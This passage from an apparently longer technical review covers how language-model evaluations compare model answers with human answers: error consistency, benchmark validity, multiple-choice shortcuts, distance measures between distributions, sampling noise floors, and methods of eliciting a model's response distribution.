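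The human comparison is also rough. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Geirhos and colleagues, who used the same human data, report that participants saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so some of their errors may reflect haste rather than how people group shapes. Eighty images is also a small sample for estimating kappa. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 trials, the 95 percent interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed earlier vision results, the gap between people and machines remained, but many reported differences between models were not statistically significant. They advise researchers to choose items that people get right about half the time, because kappa then equals the share of human results that a model copies, whatever the model's accuracy.

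The evidence for language models is more scattered. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and compared the results with three human judgments per puzzle. Models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more people solved, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. A model can also miss a question that most people answer correctly. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question that 67 percent of people correctly answered with "lantern", while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "torch".

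Other studies find that people and models make similar errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could raise or lower the accuracy of both people and models. People's accuracy was moderately consistent when they saw the problems again (r = 0.60), so their errors weren't just lapses of attention. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted reasoning errors into categories and found a similar mix in people and models, although the order of presentation affected models less. A similar mix of error types is weaker evidence than a high kappa, since two systems can make the same kinds of mistake on different items.

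*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on items both models got wrong, nearly all pairs of models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The effect was stronger for more accurate models. If a clinic that uses a doctor and a model for diagnosis replaced the doctor with a second model, it might therefore catch fewer errors, even if both models were highly accurate.

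### Tests that may not measure what they name

Unusual errors also weaken the case for giving models human exams. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions can expose it. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways no person does, they may answer those questions correctly and fail elsewhere.

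To test this, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 percent of the time when writing a new example and 40 percent of the time when editing one. They also misclassified about 27 percent of ready-made examples, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

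The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better. A defender of accuracy can also say that the remedy is to test the use of concepts directly, as this study did, and score the results by accuracy. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a high exam score still predicts success on similar exam questions, but they object to treating it as evidence of understanding, as one would with a student.

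Benchmark builders seldom fully justify that wider reading. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these articles, 78.2 percent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about an eighth took their items solely from easily obtained datasets.

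Exact matching to a reference answer was at least part of the scoring for 81.3 percent of the benchmarks. Only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of them a reader can't tell whether one model's lead exceeds sampling error.

Questions chosen for convenience can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score on them may not predict how it handles larger numbers. The reviewers consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for its stated subject. They are more cautious about its use as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

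The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and agreement between two reviewers reading the same article was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). It also records only what authors reported. A benchmark can be a good measure even if its authors never argued that it was, but its users then have to make that argument themselves.

### Answering without the question

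Multiple-choice tests may not measure what they are meant to, because a model can sometimes find the right option without reading the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen in training.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Chance |
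|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |

The answer options evidently contain clues to the right answer. In the original version of TruthfulQA, picking the odd one out of four options was often enough to answer correctly. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, more than MMLU, but a language model wrote many of the added wrong options, which seems to have made them easier to tell from the right answer.

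These results show how much information the options give away, but not whether models rely on it when they can also see the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options and examined the written reasoning of several of them. Some answers were based on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When models tried to reconstruct an MMLU question, their guess at it was correct in 77 percent of the cases where they chose the right answer and 13 percent of the cases where they chose a wrong one. The researchers treat written reasoning as soft evidence because it may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and they can't rule out that the models had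 seen some items in training.

A later audit, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), found that models could answer 83 percent of the original TruthfulQA items from the options alone. Excluding items where the models had correctly inferred the question reduced the figure to 6 percent. Removing the items with shortcuts from 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged, but removing badly written items moved some models by up to two places, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. Language models flagged the items and agreed with human annotators on roughly four items in five, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

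This is a good reply to the criticism that multiple-choice scores are mostly guesswork. But the problem remains for anyone who wants a model to answer open questions, because a user's question doesn't come with a list of options to reason backwards from.

Chandak and colleagues propose withholding the multiple-choice options. In their method, answer matching, the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. They tested this on mathematics problems where a program could determine which written answers were correct. Answer matching's agreement with the program was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, while multiple choice's was only 0.26. Changing the format also changed how models ranked on two other benchmarks.

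The method doesn't work for the many multiple-choice questions that make little sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions they examined. It also doesn't suit translations, summaries or proofs, which can be correct in many ways. Having models reason before they see the options is a simpler change that may recover some of the benefit. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple choice remained a good guide to performance as long as models reasoned in this order.

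### Which faults better tests can cure

Test builders can fix many of these faults without giving up mean accuracy. They can correct labels, rewrite ambiguous questions, remove giveaway options, draw items from a defined range of tasks and report margins of error.

Repairs to a benchmark can introduce new faults. The *BenchMarker* audit found a correct option marked as wrong in 10 percent of MMLU items and 22 percent of MMLU-Pro items. For example, one MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and its key accepts "zero" but not "does not change", which makes the test harder without making it a better test of chemistry.

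Other problems would remain even if every test item were flawless, because they come from marking each answer right or wrong and then averaging the marks. The average doesn't show which items a model missed. Evaluators can easily fix this by publishing the result for every item, which is all anyone needs to compute error consistency. But these results still treat a near miss and an absurd answer alike, and they don't show how people would have answered.

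Items that divide people are the hardest case for accuracy scores. Some test builders delete them, as SuperGLUE's did for one task, but Ying and colleagues want builders to keep them and look for more. In their checklist, Bean and colleagues also recommend metrics that preserve the variability of subjective labels.

One of the irony items, "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one," is labeled ironic in the answer key, but participants' ratings clustered at both ends of the scale. Changing the label wouldn't help, because either label would contradict one group of participants.

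## How is the distance between model answers and human answers measured?

To score a model on items that people disagree about, an evaluator turns people's answers into a distribution, obtains a comparable distribution from the model and calculates the distance between the two. The result depends on the distance formula. Two models can be equally far from people under one formula, while under another the first is twice as far away as the second.

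### From individual answers to a score

In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) compared language models' answers with surveys of religious and social attitudes in 12 Asian countries and territories. They recorded each respondent's answer as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for every other option, so averaging over respondents gives the share who chose each option. They weighted the average because surveys reach some parts of a population more easily than others.

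Suppose half of a population lives in cities, but 80 of a survey's 100 respondents do. Sixty of the city respondents and 5 of the 20 rural ones answer "yes", so the raw share is 65 percent. To correct the imbalance, the evaluator counts each city respondent as 0.625 of a person and each rural respondent as 2.5 people, which lowers the share to 50 percent. A model that answers "yes" 65 percent of the time matches the sample but is 0.15 away from the population estimate.

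The evaluator then calculates a distance for each item and averages over the items. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, use essentially this formula:

D = (1/m) Σⱼ d(Pⱼ, Qⱼ)

Here m is the number of items, d is the chosen distance, and Pⱼ and Qⱼ are the human and model distributions on item j. Averaging the distributions across items before measuring the distance would let errors cancel. If 90 percent of people say yes to one item and 10 percent say yes to another, a model that swaps the two shares is 0.80 away on each item, but the averaged answers are half yes and half no for both the people and the model.

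### What each distance ignores

Total variation distance ignores how similar the options are to each other. Three other measures are common. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the shares as ratios:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is in bits, and it usually changes if the human distribution P and the model distribution Q trade places. Options that nobody chose contribute zero, so the divergence does not depend on how the model spreads its probability over them. If the model gives no probability to an option that someone did choose, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The always-A model therefore has an infinite divergence on both the 70/30 item and the 98/2 item, although its total variation distance on the second is only 0.02.

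A common remedy is to give every option a little probability, but the divergence then depends on the amount chosen. If the evaluator replaces 1 percent of the always-A model's distribution with an even split, its divergence on the 70/30 item is 1.42 bits. With 0.1 percent, it is 2.41 bits.

*DEVBENCH* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared vision-language models with children and adults. It rescaled each model's scores by the single number that minimized the model's average divergence from people's responses. This avoids penalizing a model for being too confident overall, but it also hides whether the model's original confidence resembled people's.

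The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1 when measured in bits. Like the first two measures, it ignores the order of the options. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is larger than the divergence except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal.

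The Wasserstein distance takes order into account. It is the least amount of probability, times the number of steps it must move, needed to turn one distribution into the other. For K options one step apart, it equals

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

where F(k) is the share of answers at option k or below. Dividing by K − 1 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose half of the respondents choose 1 on a five-point scale and the other half choose 5. The table compares four models with them.

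| Model's answers | Mean | Total variation | KL (bits) | Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 1.00 | ∞ | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Half 2, half 4 | 3 | 1.00 | ∞ | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Evenly over 1 to 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.32 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.50 | ∞ | 0.31 | 2.0 |

The human mean is also 3, so the first three models match people perfectly if only the means are compared, even though one of them gives only an answer nobody chose. Total variation is the same for the first two models, since neither ever gives an answer that people gave. The Wasserstein distance is 2 for the first, because every answer must move two steps to match the human distribution, and 1 for the second. The always-1 model is closest to people by total variation and Jensen-Shannon, but it ties for farthest by Wasserstein, because half of its answers must move across the whole scale.

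In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models with unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on purchases of Korean instant noodles. For the quantity bought, no model came closer to the human distributions than a baseline that used the same pooled human distribution for every experimental condition. In this comparison, a model could match the human means well and still be further from the human distributions than the baseline was.

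The Wasserstein distance is a good measure only if the answer options are in a sensible order. OpinionQA is a collection of US survey questions that researchers often score with this distance. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) found in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that only about 40 percent of OpinionQA's answer sets form an ordered scale. One question asks whether men or women in high political office are better at being honest and ethical, and lists "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference" in that order. If an evaluator numbers the options as listed, "men are better" is one step from its opposite, "women are better", but two steps from "no difference".

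Merzlyakova and colleagues therefore also report the Jensen-Shannon distance, which they note is sensitive to rarely chosen options, and an equal mixture of the two measures. The mixture partly accounts for order, but its equal weights are arbitrary.

These formulas are related, which can help a reader spot mismatched scores. For a small Llama model in Taiwan, Shankar and colleagues list a score of 0.95. The score is one minus the scaled Wasserstein distance, so 1 is a perfect match. Beside it they list a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.88, which is close to the maximum. These two numbers can't describe the same items. Total variation never exceeds the unscaled Wasserstein distance, because probability that changes option moves at least one step, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds total variation. With five options, a score of 0.95 therefore limits the average divergence to 0.20,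 or 0.45 after taking the square root. The 0.95 probably covers non-religious questions and the 0.88 religious ones.

### Scoring one human answer at a time

An evaluator can also score a model without building a human distribution. For each person's answer y, the evaluator looks up the probability Q(y) that the model gave it and takes the negative logarithm. A model that gave the answer a probability of 0.5 is charged 1 bit, and one that gave it 0.25 is charged 2 bits. The average charge is the negative log-likelihood. Its expected value is

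−Σ Pᵢ log₂ Qᵢ = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where H(P) = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ is the response entropy, which measures how evenly people's answers spread over the options. The model can't change H(P), so it can lower its expected charge only by lowering the divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. This follows from the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1: if x is Qᵢ/Pᵢ, then Σ Pᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Pᵢ) is at most Σ(Qᵢ − Pᵢ), which can't exceed zero. The true distribution is therefore the only one that minimizes the expected negative log-likelihood.

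When 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.88 bits. The expected loss is 1.00 bit at a probability of 0.5, 1.10 bits at 0.9, and infinite at 1. Matching the human split minimizes the expected loss, but if 8 of 10 sampled people choose A, a model at 0.8 has the lowest loss on that sample.

Simpler rules don't share this property. Suppose the evaluator averages the probabilities that a model gave to people's answers. The matching model's expected score is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while the always-A model's is 0.70. Total variation has the same fault when each item has only one respondent, because the distance is then 1 − Q(y). The average distance is 0.42 for the matching model and 0.30 for the always-A model, so the evaluator would prefer the model that ignores disagreement. Squared error avoids this fault.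 *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) uses it under the name Brier score and notes that it is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected score.

Likelihood is also convenient for training. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained a model on single answers from single respondents, and the model learned the response distribution of each item without being shown one. But the scores are hard to interpret on their own, because even a perfect model scores H(P), which differs between items.

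### Setting a zero point

Raw distances are also hard to interpret. A model that spreads its answers evenly is 0.48 away from people on the 98/2 item but matches them perfectly when they are evenly divided, although it knows nothing about either item. The normalized score of Hu and colleagues measures improvement over such a model:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

U gives every option the same probability. On the 70/30 item, TVD(P, U) is 0.20, which is why the always-correct model scores −50. The score is very unstable when people are almost evenly divided. On a 51/49 item the same model would score −4,800, and on a 50/50 item the formula divides by zero.

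Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average of TVD(P, U) over the whole dataset. If a dataset consists of the 70/30 and 98/2 items, the always-A model scores −50 and 96 under the basic formula, an average of 23. The average TVD(P, U) is 0.34, so under the revised formula the model scores 12 and 94, an average of 53. The revised formula stops the more divided item from dominating the result. However, it also makes each item's score depend on the other items in the dataset, since adding near-unanimous items raises the average TVD(P, U).

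The pooled distribution that Moon and colleagues used is a harder baseline to beat than an even spread, because it already reflects what people tend to choose.

### The noise floor

A perfect score is usually unattainable because random samples differ even when they come from the same population. Suppose a population is evenly divided on a yes/no item, and a researcher asks two separate random samples of 20 people. One might split 12 to 8 and the other 9 to 11, which puts them 0.15 apart. The average distance between two such samples, called the noise floor, is about 0.13. For samples of n people, it is approximately 0.56/√n on such an item.

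| People per sample | Between two human samples | Between a perfect model and one human sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last column assumes a model that gives the exact population shares. Its distance is smaller because only the human sample adds noise. A model can therefore be closer to one group of people than a second group is, without being more typical of people than people are. In 2024 experiments by Tan and colleagues, two models had divergences of 0.008 and 0.009 from young children in a task that measures which picture a child looks at after hearing a word. The children's divergence from each other was 0.010, estimated by repeatedly splitting them into random halves. The researchers note that they did not correct this estimate for the smaller samples.

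The floor, which is the distance expected between two samples of people from the same population, rises with the number of options and falls when most people agree. If answers are spread evenly over five options, two samples of 20 people are about 0.25 apart.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, express a model's squared error as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would have the same expected error. The answers of n people drawn at random have an expected squared distance of exactly J/n from the distribution they come from, where J is 1 − Σ Pᵢ², averaged over items, and Pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i. On three sets of items with 100 human answers each, the combined votes of 32 language models were as far from the human distribution as the votes of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Li and colleagues caution that those 100 answers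 only estimate the population's distribution.

### People and models on German parliamentary debates

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) measures the total variation distance between human and model labels. Trained student assistants labeled passages as showing solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, a mixture or neither. A more detailed scheme divided solidarity and anti-solidarity into four types each, making ten labels in all.

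| Compared with human labels | Four broad labels | Ten detailed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other human annotators | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Votes of three open models | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Model labels shuffled between passages | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On the detailed labels, the three models seem nearly as close to people as people are to each other, with a model-human distance of 0.49 and a human-human distance of 0.45. Without the human-human figure, 0.49 might suggest that the models were poor annotators. On the broad labels, the models are clearly further from people. They close about two thirds of the gap between the shuffled baseline and the human-human distance, compared with 87 percent on the detailed labels.

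Even the 87 percent probably makes the models look more human-like than they are. The analysis included passages with as few as three annotators, and Kostikova and colleagues measured the human-human distance by randomly splitting the annotators ten times. With three annotators, each split compares one person with two others. If people are evenly divided between two labels, the average distance is 0.50. Three models that voted independently, as people do, would average only 0.31 from the three annotators, because both groups are larger. A human-like trio of models should therefore have scored well below the human-human distance, but this trio scored above it.

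GPT-5 gave one label per passage, so its result is easier to compare. On passages with three annotators, if a model chose its label the way a random person would, its expected distance from the annotators would be the same as in the human-human comparison. GPT-5's distance was greater than this on both sets of labels.

### How many people are enough, and what do they cost?

Halving the noise floor takes four times as many people. On an evenly divided yes/no item, two human samples need about 130 people each to come within 0.05 of each other on average, and about 800 each to come within 0.02. Weighting raises these numbers. In the city and countryside example, the 100 weighted respondents give an estimate about as precise as 64 unweighted ones. Studying small groups raises the numbers further, which is why Hu and colleagues look at one characteristic at a time, such as age or gender, rather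 than combinations.

Adding items makes the estimate of the floor more precise but doesn't lower it. A distance can't be negative, so chance differences don't cancel out across items. With 20 people per item, the average distance over 1,000 evenly divided items is still about 0.13. The same noise hardly changes the distance for a model whose answers are far from people's, so small samples make good and mediocre models look more alike than they are. Likelihood is an exception, because a single answer per item gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between two models, provided there are enough items.

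The number of people needed also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Kohli trained small models on labels from 3 to 100 annotators per item and compared the results with the full set of human answers. Training on labels from about 10 annotators achieved 87 to 95 percent of the improvement in Kullback-Leibler divergence that 100 annotators gave over training on majority votes. The models needed labels from 20 to 50 annotators to learn which items divide people. Most benchmarks collect 3 to 5 labels per item, and three people will all agree a quarter of the time on a yes/no item that splits the population in half.

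Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between more items and more people per item, and the advice conflicts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave a more stable ranking of systems than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible for the same total number of responses. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favours more responses per item, combined with measures that are sensitive to the distribution. The advice probably differs because ranking systems by average quality requires a broad sample of items, while comparing distributions requires knowing how people divide on each one.

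Collecting quick human judgments can be inexpensive. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students made 10,800 judgments in total, each working about six hours for a 75-dollar gift card. Each judgment therefore took roughly 6 seconds and cost 2 cents. At that rate, collecting 100 answers to each of 1,000 items would cost about 2,100 dollars, and collecting three answers to each would cost about 60 dollars. But these students came from one university and were checking answers. A nationally representative sample answering long questions would cost far more.

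### Matching every item without matching people

Even with unlimited respondents, comparing one item at a time can miss how answers fit together. Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A model that answers each question at random says yes half the time to each, so its distance is zero on both items. But it gives each of the four combinations a quarter of the time:

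| Combination | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Yes, no | 0 | 0.25 |
| No, yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| No, no | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The total variation distance between the joint distributions of model and human answers is 0.50, and half of the model's simulated respondents hold a pair of views that no real person holds.

Huang and colleagues found the same failure in simulated answers to an international survey of teachers. A model trained on single questions had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.012 per item in countries it had not seen in training. For combinations of answers to related questions, the divergence was 0.150. Their method trains a second model on complete questionnaires to learn which answers go together. The method then generates many complete questionnaires and reweights them until the share choosing each option matches the first model's predictions.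 This kept the divergence per item at 0.012 and reduced the divergence for combinations to 0.013.

Which method does better can also depend on which kind of match is measured. Williams and colleagues tried to make models answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as members of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. Training on Reddit posts from each group produced distributions closer to the human ones on single questions, but telling a model which group to represent reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better. Neither method came close to the human correlations. These correlations compare the average answers of the ten groups, so they don't show whether the views of each simulated person fit together.

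Researchers often use correlations because estimating a full joint distribution requires a very large sample. Ten yes/no items have 1,024 possible answer combinations. If people were spread evenly over all of them, the total variation distance between two samples of 1,000 people would be about 0.53 by chance.

Simple statistical methods are strong baselines. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), drawing each answer independently, in proportion to the share of people who gave it, was the best baseline for matching distributions but the worst for matching correlations. A Gaussian copula, which generates answers that reproduce both the human shares and the correlations, did well on both measures. It requires human data but no language model. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found that such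 a copula performed as well as the best language-model respondents.

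## How is a model's own spread of answers obtained?

A model's response distribution depends on how an evaluator obtains it, and the choice of method can change how close the model seems to people. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) compared GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with the survey answers of various groups of people. The total variation distance was 0.55 when they read the probabilities of the answer letters, but 0.23 when they asked the model to state percentages. An even spread over the options would have scored 0.36, so GPT-4 did much worse than an even spread by the first method and much better by the second.

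### Reading the probabilities of answer tokens

To use token probabilities, the evaluator labels the options with letters and looks up the model's probability for each letter as the next token. The evaluator then divides each probability by the total for all the letters, so that the shares add up to 1. If "A" has a probability of 0.42, "B" has 0.18 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.40, the result is 70 percent A and 30 percent B. This method has no sampling error because the evaluator reads the probabilities directly.

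Rescaling the probabilities of the answer letters to sum to 1 assumes that their relative sizes match how the model would divide its answers. This is doubtful when the letters have a low total probability, which may happen because the model is likely to refuse or to begin with "My answer is". If "A" has a probability of 0.014 and "B" has 0.006, the evaluator still gets a 70/30 split, although the model would start with one of these letters only 2 percent of the time.

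In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models, using 32 million simulated responses to political surveys in the US and Germany. To deal with stray tokens, they tried starting each response with "My answer is" and blocking every token that wasn't a valid answer. They also note that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens. An unlikely option may therefore appear to have zero probability, which can make a Kullback-Leibler divergence infinite.

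The order and labels of the options also affect a model's answers. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order and replaced letters with full text, then checked whether a model still gave the same answer for the same simulated person. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models they tested scored 0.27 with token probabilities, 0.60 with verbalized distributions, and 0.74 when required to write out one valid option.

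Token probabilities are also harder to use for longer answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives the example of choosing among 300 airports by their three-letter codes, where getting one distribution would take 300 to 900 passes through the model. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each option a single letter, but this limits an item to 26 options. With a reasoning model, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning it has written, so a single measurement reflects only one of many possible lines of reasoning.

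### Sampling the same question repeatedly

Repeated sampling also works for long answers and for models that reason first. The evaluator asks the same question many times and counts the answers. The spread depends on the temperature T, a setting that changes each token's probability before the program draws one:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.70 and "B" 0.30, it answers A 70 percent of the time at a sampling temperature of 1, 84 percent at 0.5, 60 percent at 2 and every time at 0. The evaluator can therefore make the same model's answers more or less divided by changing the temperature, without using any information about how people answer.

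The number of samples also matters. To measure models' views on human rights, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used the token probabilities of the numbers 1 to 5 where they were available and ten samples at temperature 1 where they weren't. If a model spreads its answers evenly over five options, the distribution of ten samples will differ from the model's own by a total variation distance of about 0.24 on average. So some of the apparent difference between two models could come from how each was measured.

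Refusals can change the result even more. Suppose people split 70/30, and 100 samples from a model contain 35 As, 15 Bs and 50 refusals. If the evaluator drops the refusals, the model matches people perfectly, but if refusing counts as a third answer, the distance is 0.50. Practice varies. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) flags unreadable replies as invalid or refused, while Merzlyakova and colleagues treat free-text replies that match no option as the survey answer "Refused".

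Merzlyakova and colleagues also point out that a model's answers vary across repeated samples because of random draws, not because of differences between individuals, as in a survey of many people. Researchers can imitate those differences by describing a different person in each prompt. Ahnert and colleagues did this with profiles of real respondents and averaged the simulated answers within groups, such as women or people from one state.

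### Asking for percentages

To get a verbalized distribution, the evaluator asks the model what share of a group would choose each option and reads the numbers from the reply. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, one reply divided the percentages among about 35 travel destinations, while repeated requests to name one destination produced almost no variety. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the verbalized distribution and the one from repeated requests only from 0.64 to 0.61.

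This method assumes that the model can estimate the shares and report them as numbers. These numbers may differ from the answers it gives when asked directly, and they can change with the wording of the request. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) prompts OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to reflect "realistic human uncertainty" and to avoid probabilities of 0 or 1 in most cases. With such a prompt, an evaluator can't tell how much of the spread comes from the instructions.

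Ahnert and colleagues found that verbalized distributions consistently came closest to the human distributions, while making the model choose one valid option was generally best for predicting individuals' answers. Having models reason first did not consistently help.

### Describing opinions and simulating them

Meister and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now of historical interest, but later researchers have adopted their design. Meister's team took 100 divisive questions from OpinionQA, a dataset that *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced to compare models' opinions with those of 60 US groups. They took another 100 from international surveys, choosing questions on which countries disagreed strongly. For a less political subject, they asked 346 people to rate how likely they were to read books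 from a list of 235.

The models had to represent groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country. In persona steering, the prompt named the group, and in few-shot steering it also included five other questions with the group's real response distributions. As a control, the researchers asked the questions without naming a group.

Besides reading token probabilities and asking for percentages, Meister and colleagues asked each model to write 30 answers in a row, as if from 30 members of the group. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers, averaged over both kinds of steering.

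| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Haiku | not reported | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Claude Opus | not reported | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Every model came closer to the groups' opinions when it gave percentages than when it simulated 30 answers. Meister and colleagues call the relative increase in distance the knowledge-to-simulation gap. It ranged from 9 percent for GPT-3.5 to 44 percent for Claude Opus. Some of the gap is sampling error, since even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it.

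A simpler test separates knowledge from simulation more clearly. The researchers told GPT-4 how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities were far from the chance given in the prompt. The results were much closer when the model gave percentages or wrote out sequences of 30 flips.

Much of GPT-4's error on the surveys came from putting too much probability on one or two options. Adjusting the temperature cut its token-probability distance from 0.550 to 0.273, but the researchers used the human answers to choose the temperature. The same adjustment hardly helped Llama 3, whose distance fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

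Meister and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to estimate the percentages. On the US opinion and book questions, the workers' average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalized distributions. The researchers don't find this reassuring, because people are known to misjudge what other groups think, and few would accept such guesses in place of a survey. The book data are also noisy, because each book has about 18 ratings per group. If a group's ratings were spread evenly over the four options, even a perfect prediction would be about 0.17 away from a sample that small.

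Naming a group encouraged stereotypes. When asked how likely they were to read a book, 13 percent of simulated Democrats answered "very unlikely", compared with 33 percent of real Democrats. Few-shot steering made this gap much smaller.

Newer models show a similar pattern, with an important exception. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared sampled and verbalized distributions on economic games and a personality survey. The table shows Wasserstein distances for three of its tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100 for the games and in steps on a five-point scale for the survey.

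| Model (sampled / verbalized) | First move in a game | Survey answer, given demographics | Survey answer, given 49 other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 / 8.9 | 0.73 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 / 5.4 | 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.36 / 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 / 6.5 | 0.88 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
| Centaur | 16.9 / 32.3 | 0.43 / 0.78 | 0.49 / 0.87 |

The three general-purpose models did better with percentages than with sampling on the first two tasks. They did better with sampling on the third, where the sampling prompts included 49 other answers from the same person, probably because such detailed prompts supply real differences between people and the model doesn't have to produce the variety itself. Centaur, a model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, did better with sampling on all three tasks. Across nine tasks, it ranked second of 20 models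 with sampling and last of 17 with percentages.

### When percentages and answers disagree

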